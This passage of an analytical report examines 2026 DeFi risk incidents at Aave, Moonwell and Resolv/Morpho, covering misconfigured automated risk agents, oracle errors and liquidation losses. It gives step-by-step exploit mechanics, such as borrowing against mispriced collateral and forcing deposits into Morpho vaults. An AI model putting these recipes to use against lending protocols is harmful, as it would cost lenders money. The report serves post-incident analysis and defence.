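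The same evidence suggests that the manual change on 7 February mattered more. At 93.8% utilisation, borrowers were paying about 4.6%. Raising the target to 94% put utilisation just below the target, and the rate fell to about 2.4%. This is only suggestive, because LlamaRisk warned that such thresholds move with market conditions. Chaos Labs says the new target gave the pool a temporary cushion of about 62,000 ether and that most of the adjustment came from the market.

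The second shortage is harder to judge because neither LlamaRisk nor Chaos Labs can show what a higher rate would have done. With Slope2 at 6.73%, borrowers paid 9% at the peak; under the old fixed slope they would have paid about 22%. LlamaRisk thinks the higher rate would have ended the shortage sooner. Chaos Labs points out that depositors withdrew over 600,000 ether from 2 February and borrowers repaid only about 340,000, yet the market avoided bad debt and a rush to unwind.

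Anyone could have seen the problem at 13:00 on 6 February, because utilisation and Slope2 are both public. An alarm that went off when the shortage grew while Slope2 fell would have needed no knowledge of the agent's code, and would have left more than a week to act before the pool nearly emptied. But acting quickly depended on Chaos Labs, which thought the agent was working properly. LlamaRisk asked Chaos Labs to publish the agent's exact settings and explain each departure from the proposal. Chaos Labs promised to report future changes, and a delegate, who votes on behalf of other token holders, repeated the request for a dated account of what had happened.

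### The price-cap agent's first update

On 10 March, token holders' approval of another agent took effect. About two hours later, the agent made its first change, to a setting for wstETH, a token that represents staked ether and gains value as staking rewards accumulate. One wstETH was worth about 1.229 ether that day, and Aave's oracle priced wstETH by multiplying this exchange rate by the price of ether.

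An attacker who could push the exchange rate up suddenly, for instance by taking over a key that controls it, could borrow against value that didn't exist. Aave therefore caps the rate. The cap starts from a past exchange rate, called the snapshot, and allows it to grow at a fixed speed:

maxRatio = snapshotRatio + growthPerSec × (now − snapshotTimestamp)

If the market rate is above maxRatio, Aave uses maxRatio instead. The two snapshot values must come from the same date, since the formula adds growth from that date. An old snapshot makes the cap too loose, because the permitted growth is faster than the real growth. The agent's job was to replace old snapshots regularly.

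Chaos Labs' program tried to set the snapshot to 1.2282, the rate seven days earlier. The stored value was 1.1572, and one update could raise it by only 3%, to 1.1919. The timestamp had no such limit, so the update set it to seven days earlier.

| | What the program intended | What took effect |
|---|---|---|
| snapshotRatio | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| snapshotTimestamp | Seven days earlier | Seven days earlier |
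| Growth allowed since then | About 0.002 | About 0.002 |
| maxRatio | About 1.230 | About 1.194 |
| Market rate | About 1.229 | About 1.229 |

Aave now valued every wstETH at 1.1939 ether, about 2.85% below the market. In dollars, the oracle price dropped from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77 in one block while the price of ether stayed the same.

The update had passed every on-chain check. According to LlamaRisk (2026), the price-cap contract checks that the new timestamp is later than the old one and no more than 180 days in the past, and that the new snapshot does not exceed the current market rate. No check compares the resulting cap with the market rate. A single update could have been consistent if it had paired the 1.1919 snapshot with a timestamp roughly four months old, which would have put the cap slightly above the market rate.

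The preparations for the agent's launch had included tightening the limit from 5% to 3%. Under the old limit, the same mistake would have produced a cap of about 1.217 and a price error of 1%, so the stricter limit made the error almost three times as large.

### Two minutes of liquidations and four hours of repair

The borrowers who suffered had all posted wstETH and borrowed ether. The two assets normally move together, so Aave lets these borrowers take on very high leverage, and many kept their health factors just above 1. A 2.85% fall in the collateral's price pushed every such loan with a health factor below about 1.03 into liquidation. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) gives the times:

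| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 09:45 | Approval of the agent takes effect |
| 11:46 | The agent's first update; liquidations begin in the same block |
| 11:48 | The last of 47 liquidations |
| 13:13 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has paused all risk-oracle updates |
| 14:11 | Chaos Labs confirms that it has found the cause |
| 15:54 | Chaos Labs and BGD Labs correct the price by hand |

The liquidations hit 34 accounts and left Aave with no bad debt. Liquidators repaid $26.57 million of debt and took wstETH worth about $27.58 million at the correct price. For each $100 of debt they repaid, the rules gave them $101 of collateral at Aave's price, but Aave was undervaluing the collateral, so those tokens were worth almost $104. LlamaRisk puts the borrowers' total loss at $1,027,795, of which $760,806 came from the wrong price and $266,989 from liquidation bonuses. Chaos Labs' figure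 of 499 ether comes to nearly the same amount at that day's price.

The price stayed wrong for another four hours but caused no more liquidations. Ether's price doesn't matter to someone who borrows ether against staked ether, so once the bots had liquidated every loan below 1.03, the others were safe. Borrowers with wstETH collateral and dollar debts were still exposed, since a fall in ether during those hours would have liquidated them too early, but ether rose slightly. Aave's stewards also cut the cap on new wstETH borrowing to one token, to stop people borrowing an asset that Aave was undervaluing.

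LlamaRisk's monitors detected the liquidations within minutes, and nobody could have done much better. The first liquidations were in the same block as the update, and most of the 47 were probably over before a person could have read an alert. Even if someone had diagnosed the error immediately, the agent couldn't have corrected it right away, because its limits required a three-day wait between updates.

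Aave recovered about a third of the loss because bots pay to compete for liquidations. While the update waited in Ethereum's public queue, a bot operator saw it and paid to have a liquidation placed directly behind it. By default, the market for these placements gives 90% of the payment to the sender of the original transaction. That sender was Chainlink's automation service, which received about 141 ether and agreed to return it to Aave. Aave also had about 13 ether in liquidation fees. Chaos Labs recommended that Aave's treasury pay the affected borrowers the rest, up to 345 ether.

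### A rare case or a missing test?

In its first report, Chaos Labs blamed a mismatch between two components and said that the price cap and its own software were well designed. Forum members asked how a correct design could produce this result, and one delegate asked whether Chaos Labs would help to pay. In a later reply under its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator but left the remaining cost with Aave's treasury. It still called the failure an edge case. The snapshot had gone more than a year without an update, so the new value had to be 6.1% higher, while wstETH normally gains less than 0.1% in a week. Chaos Labs argued that the gap could never exceed 3% with regular updates.

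That is correct for an agent already in regular use, but it is a weak defence of a first update, because the agent existed to replace old snapshots and was bound to start with one. Seven other Ethereum tokens that the agent was meant to manage, including rETH, cbETH and sUSDe, had the same problem as wstETH. LlamaRisk's figures from late April show that their stored snapshots needed increases of between 5.4% and 6.7%, and the gaps in March would have been only slightly smaller. The same method would have priced all seven roughly 2–3% too low. Chaos Labs' pause at 13:13 came 85 minutes after the last liquidation, but it may well have prevented several more rounds.

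LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply in the same thread, called the failure deterministic, meaning that the same inputs would produce it every time. The 3% limit was public and already in force. Running the update on a copy of the blockchain, or just comparing the new cap with the market rate, would have exposed the problem before anyone sent the transaction. The bot that placed its liquidation directly behind the update is evidence of this, because its operator's software must have worked out which loans the update would make unsafe while the update was still in the queue. Chaos Labs replied that it did run simulations and had executed thousands of updates safely, but that its tests hadn't covered such an old snapshot. It promised to add the missing comparison.

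LlamaRisk's other complaint was that nobody outside Chaos Labs could inspect the program. It could see each value arrive on the blockchain but not how the program had produced it. It made four requests:

- a place for LlamaRisk among the signers of manual Risk Steward changes
- a published review of each new agent before launch, asking what happens if it makes the most extreme change its limits allow
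- the same kind of review for agents already running
- private access for LlamaRisk to the tests that Chaos Labs ran on its agents

LlamaRisk was Aave's other paid risk adviser and competed for the same work, so it stood to gain from a larger role. The first request would also not have stopped the March update, because automated updates didn't pass through the manual signers. The review before launch is the most convincing of the four requests. A reviewer could have used a calculator to work out what a 3% increase with a recent timestamp would do to wstETH, without seeing Chaos Labs' code.

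One forum member suggested a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after an abnormal fall in the capped price. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must be able to sit below the market rate. If an attacker inflates the exchange rate by 20%, the cap is supposed to hold the price down, and a breaker that treated the gap as an error could disable that protection. This is a fair objection to a breaker that monitors the gap continuously, but it doesn't apply to a test that runs only when someone changes the snapshot. In an attack the market rate moves while the snapshot stays the same, whereas on 10 March the snapshot changed and the market rate did not. A contract could reject any new snapshot that puts the cap below the current rate and still let the cap limit the price between updates. Chaos Labs planned such a test for its own program and said it was discussing on-chain safeguards with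 BGD Labs.

### After Chaos Labs left

Less than a month later, Chaos Labs ended its work for Aave. It cited a disagreement over how to manage risk and a lack of funding, according to yyctrader's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding*. BGD Labs had left on 1 April, and a third long-standing contributor was winding down. Aave Labs replied in the thread *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave* that it didn't support some of Chaos Labs' demands, including a request to become the only risk adviser. Neither side gives the March incident as the main reason for the split.

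The agents stopped almost at once. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) reports that Chaos Labs' software published nothing after 8 April. Aave Labs and LlamaRisk took over as the two signers for manual changes, so LlamaRisk's first request was met because its rival left. People then had to do the agents' work. After the rsETH theft ten days later, Aave took 21 hours to start lowering its ether rates by hand. The February agent might have been faster, but its formula raised rates in a shortage.

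Updating price caps by hand carries the opposite risk from the March error, because a neglected cap can end up too high. On 28 April, LlamaRisk found caps that relied on snapshots up to 810 days old. The worst was for sUSDe, a dollar token that pays a return, whose cap on Ethereum was 52% above the market rate. If an attacker had inflated the exchange rate that far, $100 of sUSDe would have counted as $152. With a liquidation threshold of 94%, that supports up to $143 of debt, so lenders could have lost $43. Nobody is known to have tried this. Most of the snapshots dated from 2024, so they had gone stale while Chaos Labs was still in charge, and the price-cap agent was built to replace them. LlamaRisk proposed new snapshots for 21 caps and a much lower growth allowance for sUSDe.

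LlamaRisk also wants to automate again. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* starts with principal tokens from the protocol Pendle, which work like bonds. Each pays a fixed amount on a set date and trades at a discount until then. Aave values one as:

price = 1 − yearly discount × years left

An agent would adjust the discount as the market moves. The program would run on Chainlink's network with its settings public on the blockchain, and Aave's token holders would own the contracts. This addresses much of the complaint about hidden code.

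The proposal also limits how far the agent can lower the oracle price in one update, but not how far it can raise it, because a higher price can't liquidate anyone who uses the token as collateral. In its tests, LlamaRisk capped each fall at 0.1% of the token's final value. Suppose a token has half a year left and the discount should go from 10% to 12%. The price then has to fall from 0.95 to 0.94, which takes ten updates with a compulsory wait between them. A faulty 0.1% update could liquidate only borrowers whose health factor is almost exactly 1. But when the market price does fall fast, Aave overvalues the token for longer and lenders carry the risk.

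The new agent keeps the existing Agent Hub, whose checks approved the March update. It publishes and executes each change in a single transaction, so nobody would see a new value before it takes effect. *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)* had proposed a timelock between publication and execution for changes that people make.

By August 2026, the new agent's contracts were on Ethereum, but the vote to activate them had not yet taken place, according to LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026). Slope2 and the price caps were due to be automated later. In August, LlamaRisk published thirteen sets of manual changes to caps, interest rates and other settings.

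## Moonwell, February 2026: an error noticed quickly whose correction had to wait for a vote

On 15 February 2026, about three weeks before the price-cap error at Aave, a smaller lending protocol called Moonwell began valuing a $2,200 token at $1.12. Its risk manager, Anthias Labs, responded in about four minutes, but replacing the faulty oracle required a vote and a timelock that together took five days. The bots that then liquidated loans followed fixed rules. A language model had helped write the faulty update, but it didn't choose or send any transactions.

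### A missing multiplication

The token was cbETH, a receipt for ether staked through the exchange Coinbase. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and ether was trading at roughly $1,960, so the oracle should have multiplied the two and reported about $2,200. The new oracle skipped the multiplication and reported a price of $1.12. Rekt's *Moonwell* traces the fault to proposal MIP-X43, which was meant to install Chainlink contracts that capture some of the profit liquidators make from price updates.

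Suppose a borrower had posted 10 cbETH and owed $12,000 in USDC, with a liquidation threshold of 80% and a bonus of 5%:

| | Correct price | Faulty price |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the collateral | $22,000 | $11.20 |
| Health factor | 1.47 | 0.0007 |
| Debt a liquidator repays to take all 10 cbETH | Cannot liquidate | $10.67 |

The price was too low by a factor of almost 2,000, so a loan backed only by cbETH stayed safe only if its health factor had been about 2,000 or more. With 10 cbETH as collateral, that means a debt of less than $9. A rule limiting liquidators to repaying half the debt, like Aave's, would have made no difference, because $10.67 is far below half of $12,000.

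The liquidator makes almost $22,000. The borrower still has the $12,000 in USDC and has no reason to repay it, so the borrower's loss is about $10,000. The lenders lose the other $11,989.

### Who lost the money

Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. At the faulty price, the tokens were valued at about $1,230, so liquidators had to repay at most about that much to get them.

Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt. According to Rekt's breakdown, borrowers owed $1.03 million of this in cbETH itself, probably mostly because people exploited the error in the other direction. With a borrowing limit of 80%, someone who deposited $100 of another token could borrow 71 cbETH, worth $157,000, and never return it. The remaining $746,000 was spread over ten other assets, mainly ether and USDC. Moonwell first said, in statements quoted in ITC.ua's *Ошибка в коде от ИИ Claude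 Opus 4.6*, that the problem affected only the cbETH market. Only cbETH was mispriced, but the losses extended to the other assets.

Moonwell later reviewed all liquidations from 14 to 18 February and found net losses of $2.68 million among about 181 borrowers, according to MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026). This is more than the 1,096 cbETH were worth, so the review may have counted later liquidations or other collateral, or used a higher ether price. The figure can't be reliably added to the bad debt without knowing how Moonwell defined a net loss. If a net loss is the collateral taken minus the debt liquidators repaid, the borrower in the example lost $21,989, even though they still have $12,000 of borrowed money in their wallet.

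The recovery plan proposed paying these borrowers about $310,000 at first, or 12% of their losses, and the rest out of future revenue. The first payment would come from the treasury of a separate Moonwell community, whose own lending markets had closed in January.

### What the caps could and couldn't stop

Rekt gives the times of the update and the first response:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
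| 15 February, 18:01 | The update takes effect; liquidations begin in the same block |
| About 18:05 | Anthias Labs notices the error and cuts the cbETH borrowing cap to 0.01 |
| Later | Moonwell announces that the cbETH deposit cap is also down to 0.01 |
| 20 February, about 18:00 | Earliest time at which a five-day process could replace the oracle |
| 26 February | A news report describes the error as corrected |

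The last entry refers to Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026).

Anthias Labs could change the caps on its own because token holders had given it that power. But the caps limit only new loans and deposits, so liquidations continued after both caps had dropped to almost zero.

The cuts prevented anyone from borrowing more underpriced cbETH. If Rekt's four-minute figure is right, people had already taken most of the $1.03 million by then, so leaving the cap alone for even an hour could have emptied the pool.

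### Why the correction took five days

According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, any oracle correction needs a five-day voting and timelock period, "which could not be bypassed." It makes sense to protect the oracle setting, because anyone who can choose a protocol's oracle can declare a worthless token valuable and borrow everything in the pools against it.

In March, an attempted takeover of Moonwell showed what the delay is for. Someone spent about $1,800 on voting tokens and proposed giving themselves control of seven Moonwell markets. BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control* reports that more than $1 million of users' money was at risk. The day before voting closed, 68% of the votes were against the proposal. Without a voting period, the attacker could have used the tokens to pass it before anyone else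 voted.

Powers to act quickly also attract thieves. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* describes how attackers posed as a trading firm and obtained what amounted to pre-signed approval from the Security Council of Drift, a derivatives exchange. In April 2026 they used it to take about $285 million in twelve minutes.

On paper, Moonwell had some emergency routes around its normal process. A May 2024 Moonwell proposal described a guardian that could fast-track changes past a 24-hour timelock in certain circumstances. If that still applied in 2026, it would have saved one day of the five, because a vote would still have been needed. Moonwell's *Break Glass Guardian* describes a stronger power to transfer control of parts of the protocol to another address, whose holder might then have replaced the oracle without a vote. But using this power would have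 meant taking control away from token holders to fix one price, and the auditors at Halborn had flagged the role as too powerful in 2022.

The delay is also supposed to catch careless changes, but it failed to catch this one. MIP-X43 was a governance proposal, so it had presumably gone through the same process, and 99.1% of votes supported it. Anyone could have run the proposal on a copy of the blockchain, with almost no effort, and seen cbETH at $1.12. Moonwell had several days to do this before the update took effect, and no time afterwards.

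### Reviewers, a language model and a test that accepted $1.12

The update's code history lists Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, as a co-author. GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the code.

This led to headlines about an AI-written exploit, and the OECD's incident database entry, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), says that the model co-authored faulty code. The public evidence is weaker than that suggests. The changes Rekt attributes to Claude are small repairs, such as removing an unused import and handling negative prices, and don't include the line that selected the wrong price feed. Rekt still concludes that the AI made the error. It seems fairer to say that the model worked on the update and didn't catch the mistake, and neither did Copilot,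 the human reviewers or the voters.

One change attributed to Claude was a test that the oracle's price was greater than zero, which a price of $1.12 passes. Mikko Ohtamaa of the trading firm Trading Strategy said automated tests normally catch this kind of error, whoever writes the code, but that here "there was no test case for price sanity."

He is probably right. A test could compare the prices from each new oracle and the one it replaces, and fail if they differ by more than 2%. For cbETH the difference was 99.95%. If the proposal itself had contained the same check, the bad price would have cancelled the whole update. As with the snapshot check suggested for Aave, real market movements would rarely trigger it.

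Moonwell had also had a recent warning. In November 2025, its oracle valued wrsETH, another token based on staked ether, at about $5.8 million. An attacker exploited this within 30 seconds, leaving Moonwell with $3.7 million of bad debt. A week after the attack and three months before the February update went live, Behnke (2025) pointed out in *Explained* that Moonwell had no guardrails against unrealistic prices.

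### Would pausing liquidations have helped?

Token holders unanimously approved the May 2024 proposal, which gave Moonwell's Security Council, a group of five people and firms, the power to pause liquidations. Liquidations continued in February 2026, so the council apparently didn't use this power. Neither Rekt nor Protos explains why.

A pause after the first alert might not have saved much. Rekt says bots had taken the 1,096 cbETH before Anthias Labs cut the cap. If so, and if the gap between the value of that cbETH and Moonwell's loss figure comes entirely from later liquidations, pausing at 18:05 would have saved borrowers around $270,000. A council would also struggle to act that fast, because several members have to sign. *Legitimate Overrides*, a study of emergency interventions in DeFi, finds that security councils typically take about 90 minutes to contain an incident, while teams'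 own signers take about 30.

A pause would have worked much better if it had started before the update. The council could have stopped liquidations, let the new oracle go live, compared its prices with the market, which would have taken minutes, and then switched liquidations back on.

That only works if the council can lift its own pause. Gauntlet (2023) says guardians on similar protocols can't, and that restarting a function takes a normal vote. Moonwell's proposal is unclear about this. It says the guardian can switch functions on and off at any time, but also that only a vote can re-enable them. If restarting needs a vote, every mistaken pause lasts for days.

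Lenders bear the risk of a long pause. At a threshold of 80%, a loan with a health factor of 1.05 has $131 of collateral for each $100 of debt. If the collateral's price falls by 30% while liquidations are off, it is worth $92 and the lenders are short by $8. Council members might also have loans of their own to protect.

In February, though, pausing cbETH liquidations would have harmed almost nobody except the liquidators. Lenders had little to gain from liquidations that sold $2,200 of collateral for a dollar. Borrowers could still have repaid their loans and withdrawn their cbETH, because such guardians can't block either, according to Gauntlet. The pause would have had to cover only loans backed by cbETH, because stopping every liquidation on the protocol for five days would have put at risk many lenders who had nothing to do with the error. Gauntlet describes pauses for individual assets,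 but Moonwell's proposal doesn't say whether its own pause worked that way.

### Moonwell's other losses

The February error was Moonwell's third pricing failure in just over four months. During the crash of 10 October 2025, its oracles priced three small tokens below what exchanges were paying. Anthias Labs' *Moonwell Oracle Exploit Timeline* shows how a trader used flash loans to borrow the tokens at the low price and sell them at the higher one. The trades left Moonwell with $1.7 million of bad debt. Token holders voted to cover it with Moonwell's reserves on Base, which held about the same amount. That may explain why the February borrowers had to wait for future revenue.

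The fourth and largest failure occurred on 27 August 2026, when an attacker drove up the price of MAMO, a thinly traded token that Moonwell accepted as collateral, and borrowed against it. The Block's *Moonwell investigates lending market issue on Base* (2026) puts the loss at about $8.7 million. A test comparing old and new oracles wouldn't have caught the attack, because the attacker had moved the market price itself, reportedly by spending $7 million on MAMO.

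Moonwell again responded by cutting caps, this time on all borrowing and on deposits of two tokens (Harrison, 2026, *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*). This was the right response because the attacker needed new loans, but the security firm Blockaid didn't raise its alarm until about an hour after the attack began. Moonwell doesn't appear to have changed its emergency powers between the two incidents or since.

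People who had deposited cbBTC, a bitcoin token, were still waiting for their money in November. Basis Desk, whose articles are AI-generated, reported in *Moonwell cbBTC Suppliers Request Bad-Debt Remediation Plan* (2026) that cash and healthy loans covered only about 22% of their deposits in late September. Bots withdrew any repayments as soon as they arrived. One depositor asked Moonwell for a queue that would divide repayments in proportion to what each person was owed.

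## Resolv, March 2026: automated vaults and a broken market

On 22 March 2026, someone with a stolen key created about 80 million USR, a token meant to be worth one dollar, and sold enough to make about $25 million. Resolv, the protocol behind USR, let that key alone approve the creation of any amount, however little the customer had paid in. Several oracles kept valuing nearly worthless collateral at its full price, the opposite of the error at Moonwell in February, when an oracle valued good collateral at almost nothing.

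Lenders on Morpho lost roughly $5–6 million. Most of that money was in other markets when USR collapsed, and vault software then moved it into the broken market. All of the software involved followed fixed rules.

### One pass of the loop

Several curators had approved markets that lent USDC against USR or against wstUSR, a wrapped version that earns a return. Pellicer's *The Resolv Hack* puts the first mint at 02:21 UTC and USR's low of 2.5 cents at 02:38. The price then recovered only to between about 15 and 40 cents. Many of the markets did not reflect these price changes because their curators had chosen oracles with a constant price, as Exponential's *The Key That Printed $25 Million* (2026) explains. Sentora's *Market Incident Report* says some venues still valued wstUSR at $1.13.

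Suppose a trader can buy wstUSR at 30 cents. The main Morpho market had a liquidation threshold of 91.5%, which on Morpho is also the most anyone can borrow against collateral.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| The trader buys 100,000 wstUSR | Pays $30,000 |
| The trader posts them as collateral, and the oracle values them at $1.13 each | Counts as $113,000 |
| The trader borrows USDC, just under the limit | Receives $103,000 |
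| The trader never repays | Keeps $73,000 |
| The lenders hold the wstUSR against a $103,000 debt | Lose $73,000 |

The trade is profitable whenever the token costs less than the oracle price times the threshold, here $1.03. Liquidators won't help, because the loan looks safe at the oracle's price, and once interest pushes the health factor below 1, they would have to pay over $100,000 for tokens worth $30,000.

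Only the market's available cash limits borrowing, so traders borrow until utilisation reaches 100% and the interest rate jumps. On the earlier illustrative curve for a lending pool, the rate for lenders would be 65% a year, and an allocator that compares rates would rank this market above everything else in the vault. But the interest on the $103,000 loan, about $183 a day, is only added to a debt that nobody intends to repay.

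If a vault then supplies another $1 million, traders need about $290,000 of wstUSR to borrow all of it. The lenders lose $710,000, utilisation returns to 100%, and the rate is as attractive as before. Robdog, who works on the hedging protocol Cork, described automated vaults pouring USDC into the Resolv markets because of this rate.

### What brought in the new money

Chaos Labs' *DeFi's Contagion Loop* and *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit*, c4lvin's (2026) analysis for the research firm Four Pillars, both blame Morpho's Public Allocator, a contract that a curator can add to a vault as an allocator. It is meant for cases where one of a vault's separate markets runs out of cash while another has plenty.

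Morpho's *Public Allocator* gives the example of a user who wants to borrow 1,000 ether from a market that has only 200. A call to the contract moves the other 800 from the vault's holdings in other markets, and the user borrows the full amount in the same transaction. Anyone can call the contract. The curator limits these transfers with flow caps, which set how much can move into and out of each market.

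The Public Allocator moves money when the borrower instructs it to, regardless of yield. A trader with cheap wstUSR didn't have to wait for a 65% rate to attract an allocation program, and could get the vault's cash directly.

Most of the on-chain evidence comes from Omer Goldberg, the founder of Chaos Labs, whose timeline c4lvin relays. Before the hack, borrowers in the main wstUSR market owed only about $4,900. Starting at 02:41, Gauntlet's vaults supplied money in instalments for about 90 minutes, and borrowers took each one immediately. Altogether, curators' vaults supplied about $6.2 million, 96% of it from Gauntlet. This pattern fits traders calling the Public Allocator, although a Gauntlet program that moved money toward higher interest rates could have left a similar one.

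Chaos Labs competes with the curators it criticises and uses the same article to promote its own automation. Pellicer also attributes a loss of about $6 million at Gauntlet's USDC Core vault to the Public Allocator, but he writes for Sentora, which runs rival vaults. Robdog's post ends with an advertisement for Cork's hedges.

OAK Research's *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026) originally gave the same explanation, but OAK corrected it on 24 March after talking to 9Summits, a curator that had lost money. According to the correction, outsiders forced the money in by making deposits in the vaults' names. OAK didn't update the article's closing list, which still attributes $6.2 million of bad debt to the Public Allocator.

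The timing suggests that both things happened. According to c4lvin, 9Summits kept supplying the market for about ten hours. But 9Summits says it had acted by 03:00, and that a series of 32 transactions bypassed its defences at 12:33, about ten hours after the first mint. Goldberg may well have mistaken those forced deposits for the curator's own, since both increase the vault's holding in the market.

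The Public Allocator remains the better explanation for Gauntlet's money. The inflow began three minutes after USR hit its low, when the flow caps were probably still open, which would have made forced deposits unnecessary. Robdog reports that curators began adjusting their flow caps within 12 minutes but that the inflows outpaced them. The Public Allocator takes money out of a vault's other markets, while a forced deposit brings in money from outside. None of these accounts breaks down Gauntlet's $6 million by source, so some of it could still have come from forced deposits.

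c4lvin offers three possible reasons for Gauntlet's large share: bigger flow caps, bigger vaults or a slower response. Whichever it was, the caps were far too loose for this market. They let in over 1,200 times as much as anyone had been borrowing there. A cap of $100,000 would have limited a vault's loss by this route to about that amount, even if its staff had slept until noon.

### Deposits that a vault cannot refuse

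A Morpho vault's supply cap limits what the curator's own allocators can put into a market. But Morpho's underlying market contract lets anyone make a deposit and credit it to someone else, including a vault. Such a deposit amounts to a gift. In the first generation of Morpho's vaults, it raises the value of every depositor's share, so an attacker who owns most of the vault gets most of the gift back.

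Suppose a vault holds $1 million of other people's money, all of it in healthy markets, and the curator has set the cap on the wstUSR market to zero:

1. The attacker takes a flash loan of $10 million and deposits $9 million in the vault, which makes the attacker the owner of 90% of it.
2. The attacker deposits the other $1 million in the wstUSR market in the vault's name. The vault now counts $11 million of assets, and the attacker's share is worth $9.9 million.
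3. The attacker posts wstUSR that cost $290,000 and borrows the $1 million back.
4. The attacker withdraws $9.9 million from the vault and repays the flash loan. After the cost of the wstUSR, $610,000 is left.

The other depositors now have $100,000 in cash and a $1 million loan backed by tokens worth $290,000. They have lost $610,000 through a market in which the vault was not supposed to invest.

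Morpho gives the general condition. The attack pays if the attacker can buy the collateral for less than

oracle price × liquidation threshold × σ

where σ is the attacker's share of the vault. With wstUSR at 30 cents, σ has to be above 29%. This is why Morpho tells curators to empty the supply queue, the list of markets that receive new deposits. With an empty queue nobody can join the vault, so an attacker has to make do with whatever share they already hold. But at USR's lowest price, a share of under 3% would have been enough.

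Emptying the queue is only a temporary measure. The danger ends when the curator removes the market from the vault's withdrawal queue, the list of markets it can withdraw from. The curator can do this immediately if the vault has no money in the market or can withdraw all of it. At 100% utilisation, the vault can't withdraw its money, so the curator has to force the removal and wait for a timelock to expire.

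OAK Research says Morpho's documentation warned that a cap of zero would not prevent losses, but that the warning apparently hadn't reached curators properly. OAK quoted the warning two days after the hack, and it may have been written in those two days. In January 2026, Morpho's emergency procedure for an unsafe market was to set the cap to zero and withdraw whatever cash was available, much as the curators tried to do. *Resolv USR Exploit* (2026), an anonymous analysis, says the curator Re7 Labs reported the forced deposits to Morpho after the attack and that Morpho then advised all curators to change their supply queues.

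### Who reacted, and when

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | First mint |
| By about 02:36 | Inverse Finance, another lending protocol, pauses its wstUSR market |
| 02:38 | USR reaches 2.5 cents |
| 02:41 | Money from Gauntlet's vaults starts to arrive |
| 02:46 | Re7's monitoring raises an alert |
| 03:00 to 03:02 | Re7 sets its caps to zero; 9Summits also acts at about 03:00 |
| About 04:10 | The inflow from Gauntlet's vaults ends |
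| About 05:20 | Resolv pauses its own protocol |
| 12:33 | Forced deposits hit 9Summits |

This failure was slow enough for people to intervene, unlike the two-minute failure of Aave's price-cap agent. If Gauntlet's money arrived at an even pace, a curator who closed the caps at 03:00 would have stopped almost four-fifths of it. No source gives a minute-by-minute account of what Gauntlet's staff did, so it isn't clear whether they ended the inflow at about 04:10 or the flow caps had run out. *The Resolv USR Exploit* (Sawinyh, 2026) reports that Gauntlet paused deposits on some vaults and at first described its exposure as limited to a few high-yield ones.

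Re7 acted quickly but still lost money in two markets. *Resolv USR Exploit* reports that Re7 removed the affected markets from its supply queues. Removing only those markets leaves a vault open to deposits through the others, so an attacker can still buy a large share of it. Morpho currently advises removing every market from the queue, including the one that only holds idle cash.

The curator kpk, which used a program, may have been the fastest to respond. Hypernative's *When the Resolv Exploit Hit, kpk's Depositors Lost Nothing* (2026) describes how a price monitor detected the fall in RLP, Resolv's riskier token, which is meant to absorb losses before USR does. The alert triggered an agent that set the cap to zero. When a borrower later repaid, the vault withdrew its money in the same block.

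Hypernative, which sells the monitoring, says the price alert came before the second mint. If Sentora has the time of the second mint right, the alert would have come within nine minutes of the first, but CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* puts the second mint about two hours after the first. Hypernative also says the alert came within minutes of the first mint, which fits Sentora's timing better.

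kpk's depositors probably got their money back more because of the collateral behind its loans than because its agent acted quickly. The loans were backed by RLP, and in the largest such market on Morpho, borrowers owed $2.4 million against collateral worth $13.3 million at 82 cents per RLP. Even at 52 cents, the price Robdog gives, the collateral would have been worth $8.4 million. Some individual loans may have exceeded their collateral, but most borrowers had a reason to repay and recover their tokens. In the wstUSR market, a trader who had borrowed $1.03 against a 30-cent token had no such reason, so the same agent could have stopped new lending there but could not have recovered money already lent.

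Resolv also had an arrangement with Hypernative for real-time monitoring, according to Sawinyh, yet Resolv took about three hours to pause. Collecting the four signatures required for a pause took about an hour of that, while creating USR had required only one signature. At kpk, the alert triggered the remedy directly.

### How much the vaults lost

Chaos Labs listed each vault's exposure as of the afternoon of 23 March. These are the entries for vaults on Morpho:

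| Vaults | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Gauntlet USDC Core and Frontier | $6.05 million |
| Resolv USDC, also run by Gauntlet | $1.02 million |
| Clearstar, two vaults | $1.00 million |
| Gauntlet's Extrafi and Seamless vaults | $0.82 million |
| Re7 Labs | $0.43 million |
| Everstone | $0.39 million |
| kpk | $0.22 million |
| MEV Capital, 9Summits, Keyrock and Apostro | $0.15 million |
| Total | $10.08 million |

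On these figures, Gauntlet had 78% of the exposure. The 96% that OAK reports as Gauntlet's share of total losses seems to be its share of the $6.2 million that went into the wstUSR market. Exposure also differs from loss, as the kpk entry shows.

*Resolv USR Exploit* puts the bad debt on Morpho at $5.95 million, of which $4.95 million was in the wstUSR market. This is probably too high, because the site values one wstUSR at only 0.17 USR, although an oracle price of $1.13 implies that it was worth more than one USR. Borrowers needed at least 6 million wstUSR to borrow $6.2 million. With USR at 33 cents, those tokens were worth about $2.2 million, so the shortfall in that market was at most about $4 million and the total about $5 million.

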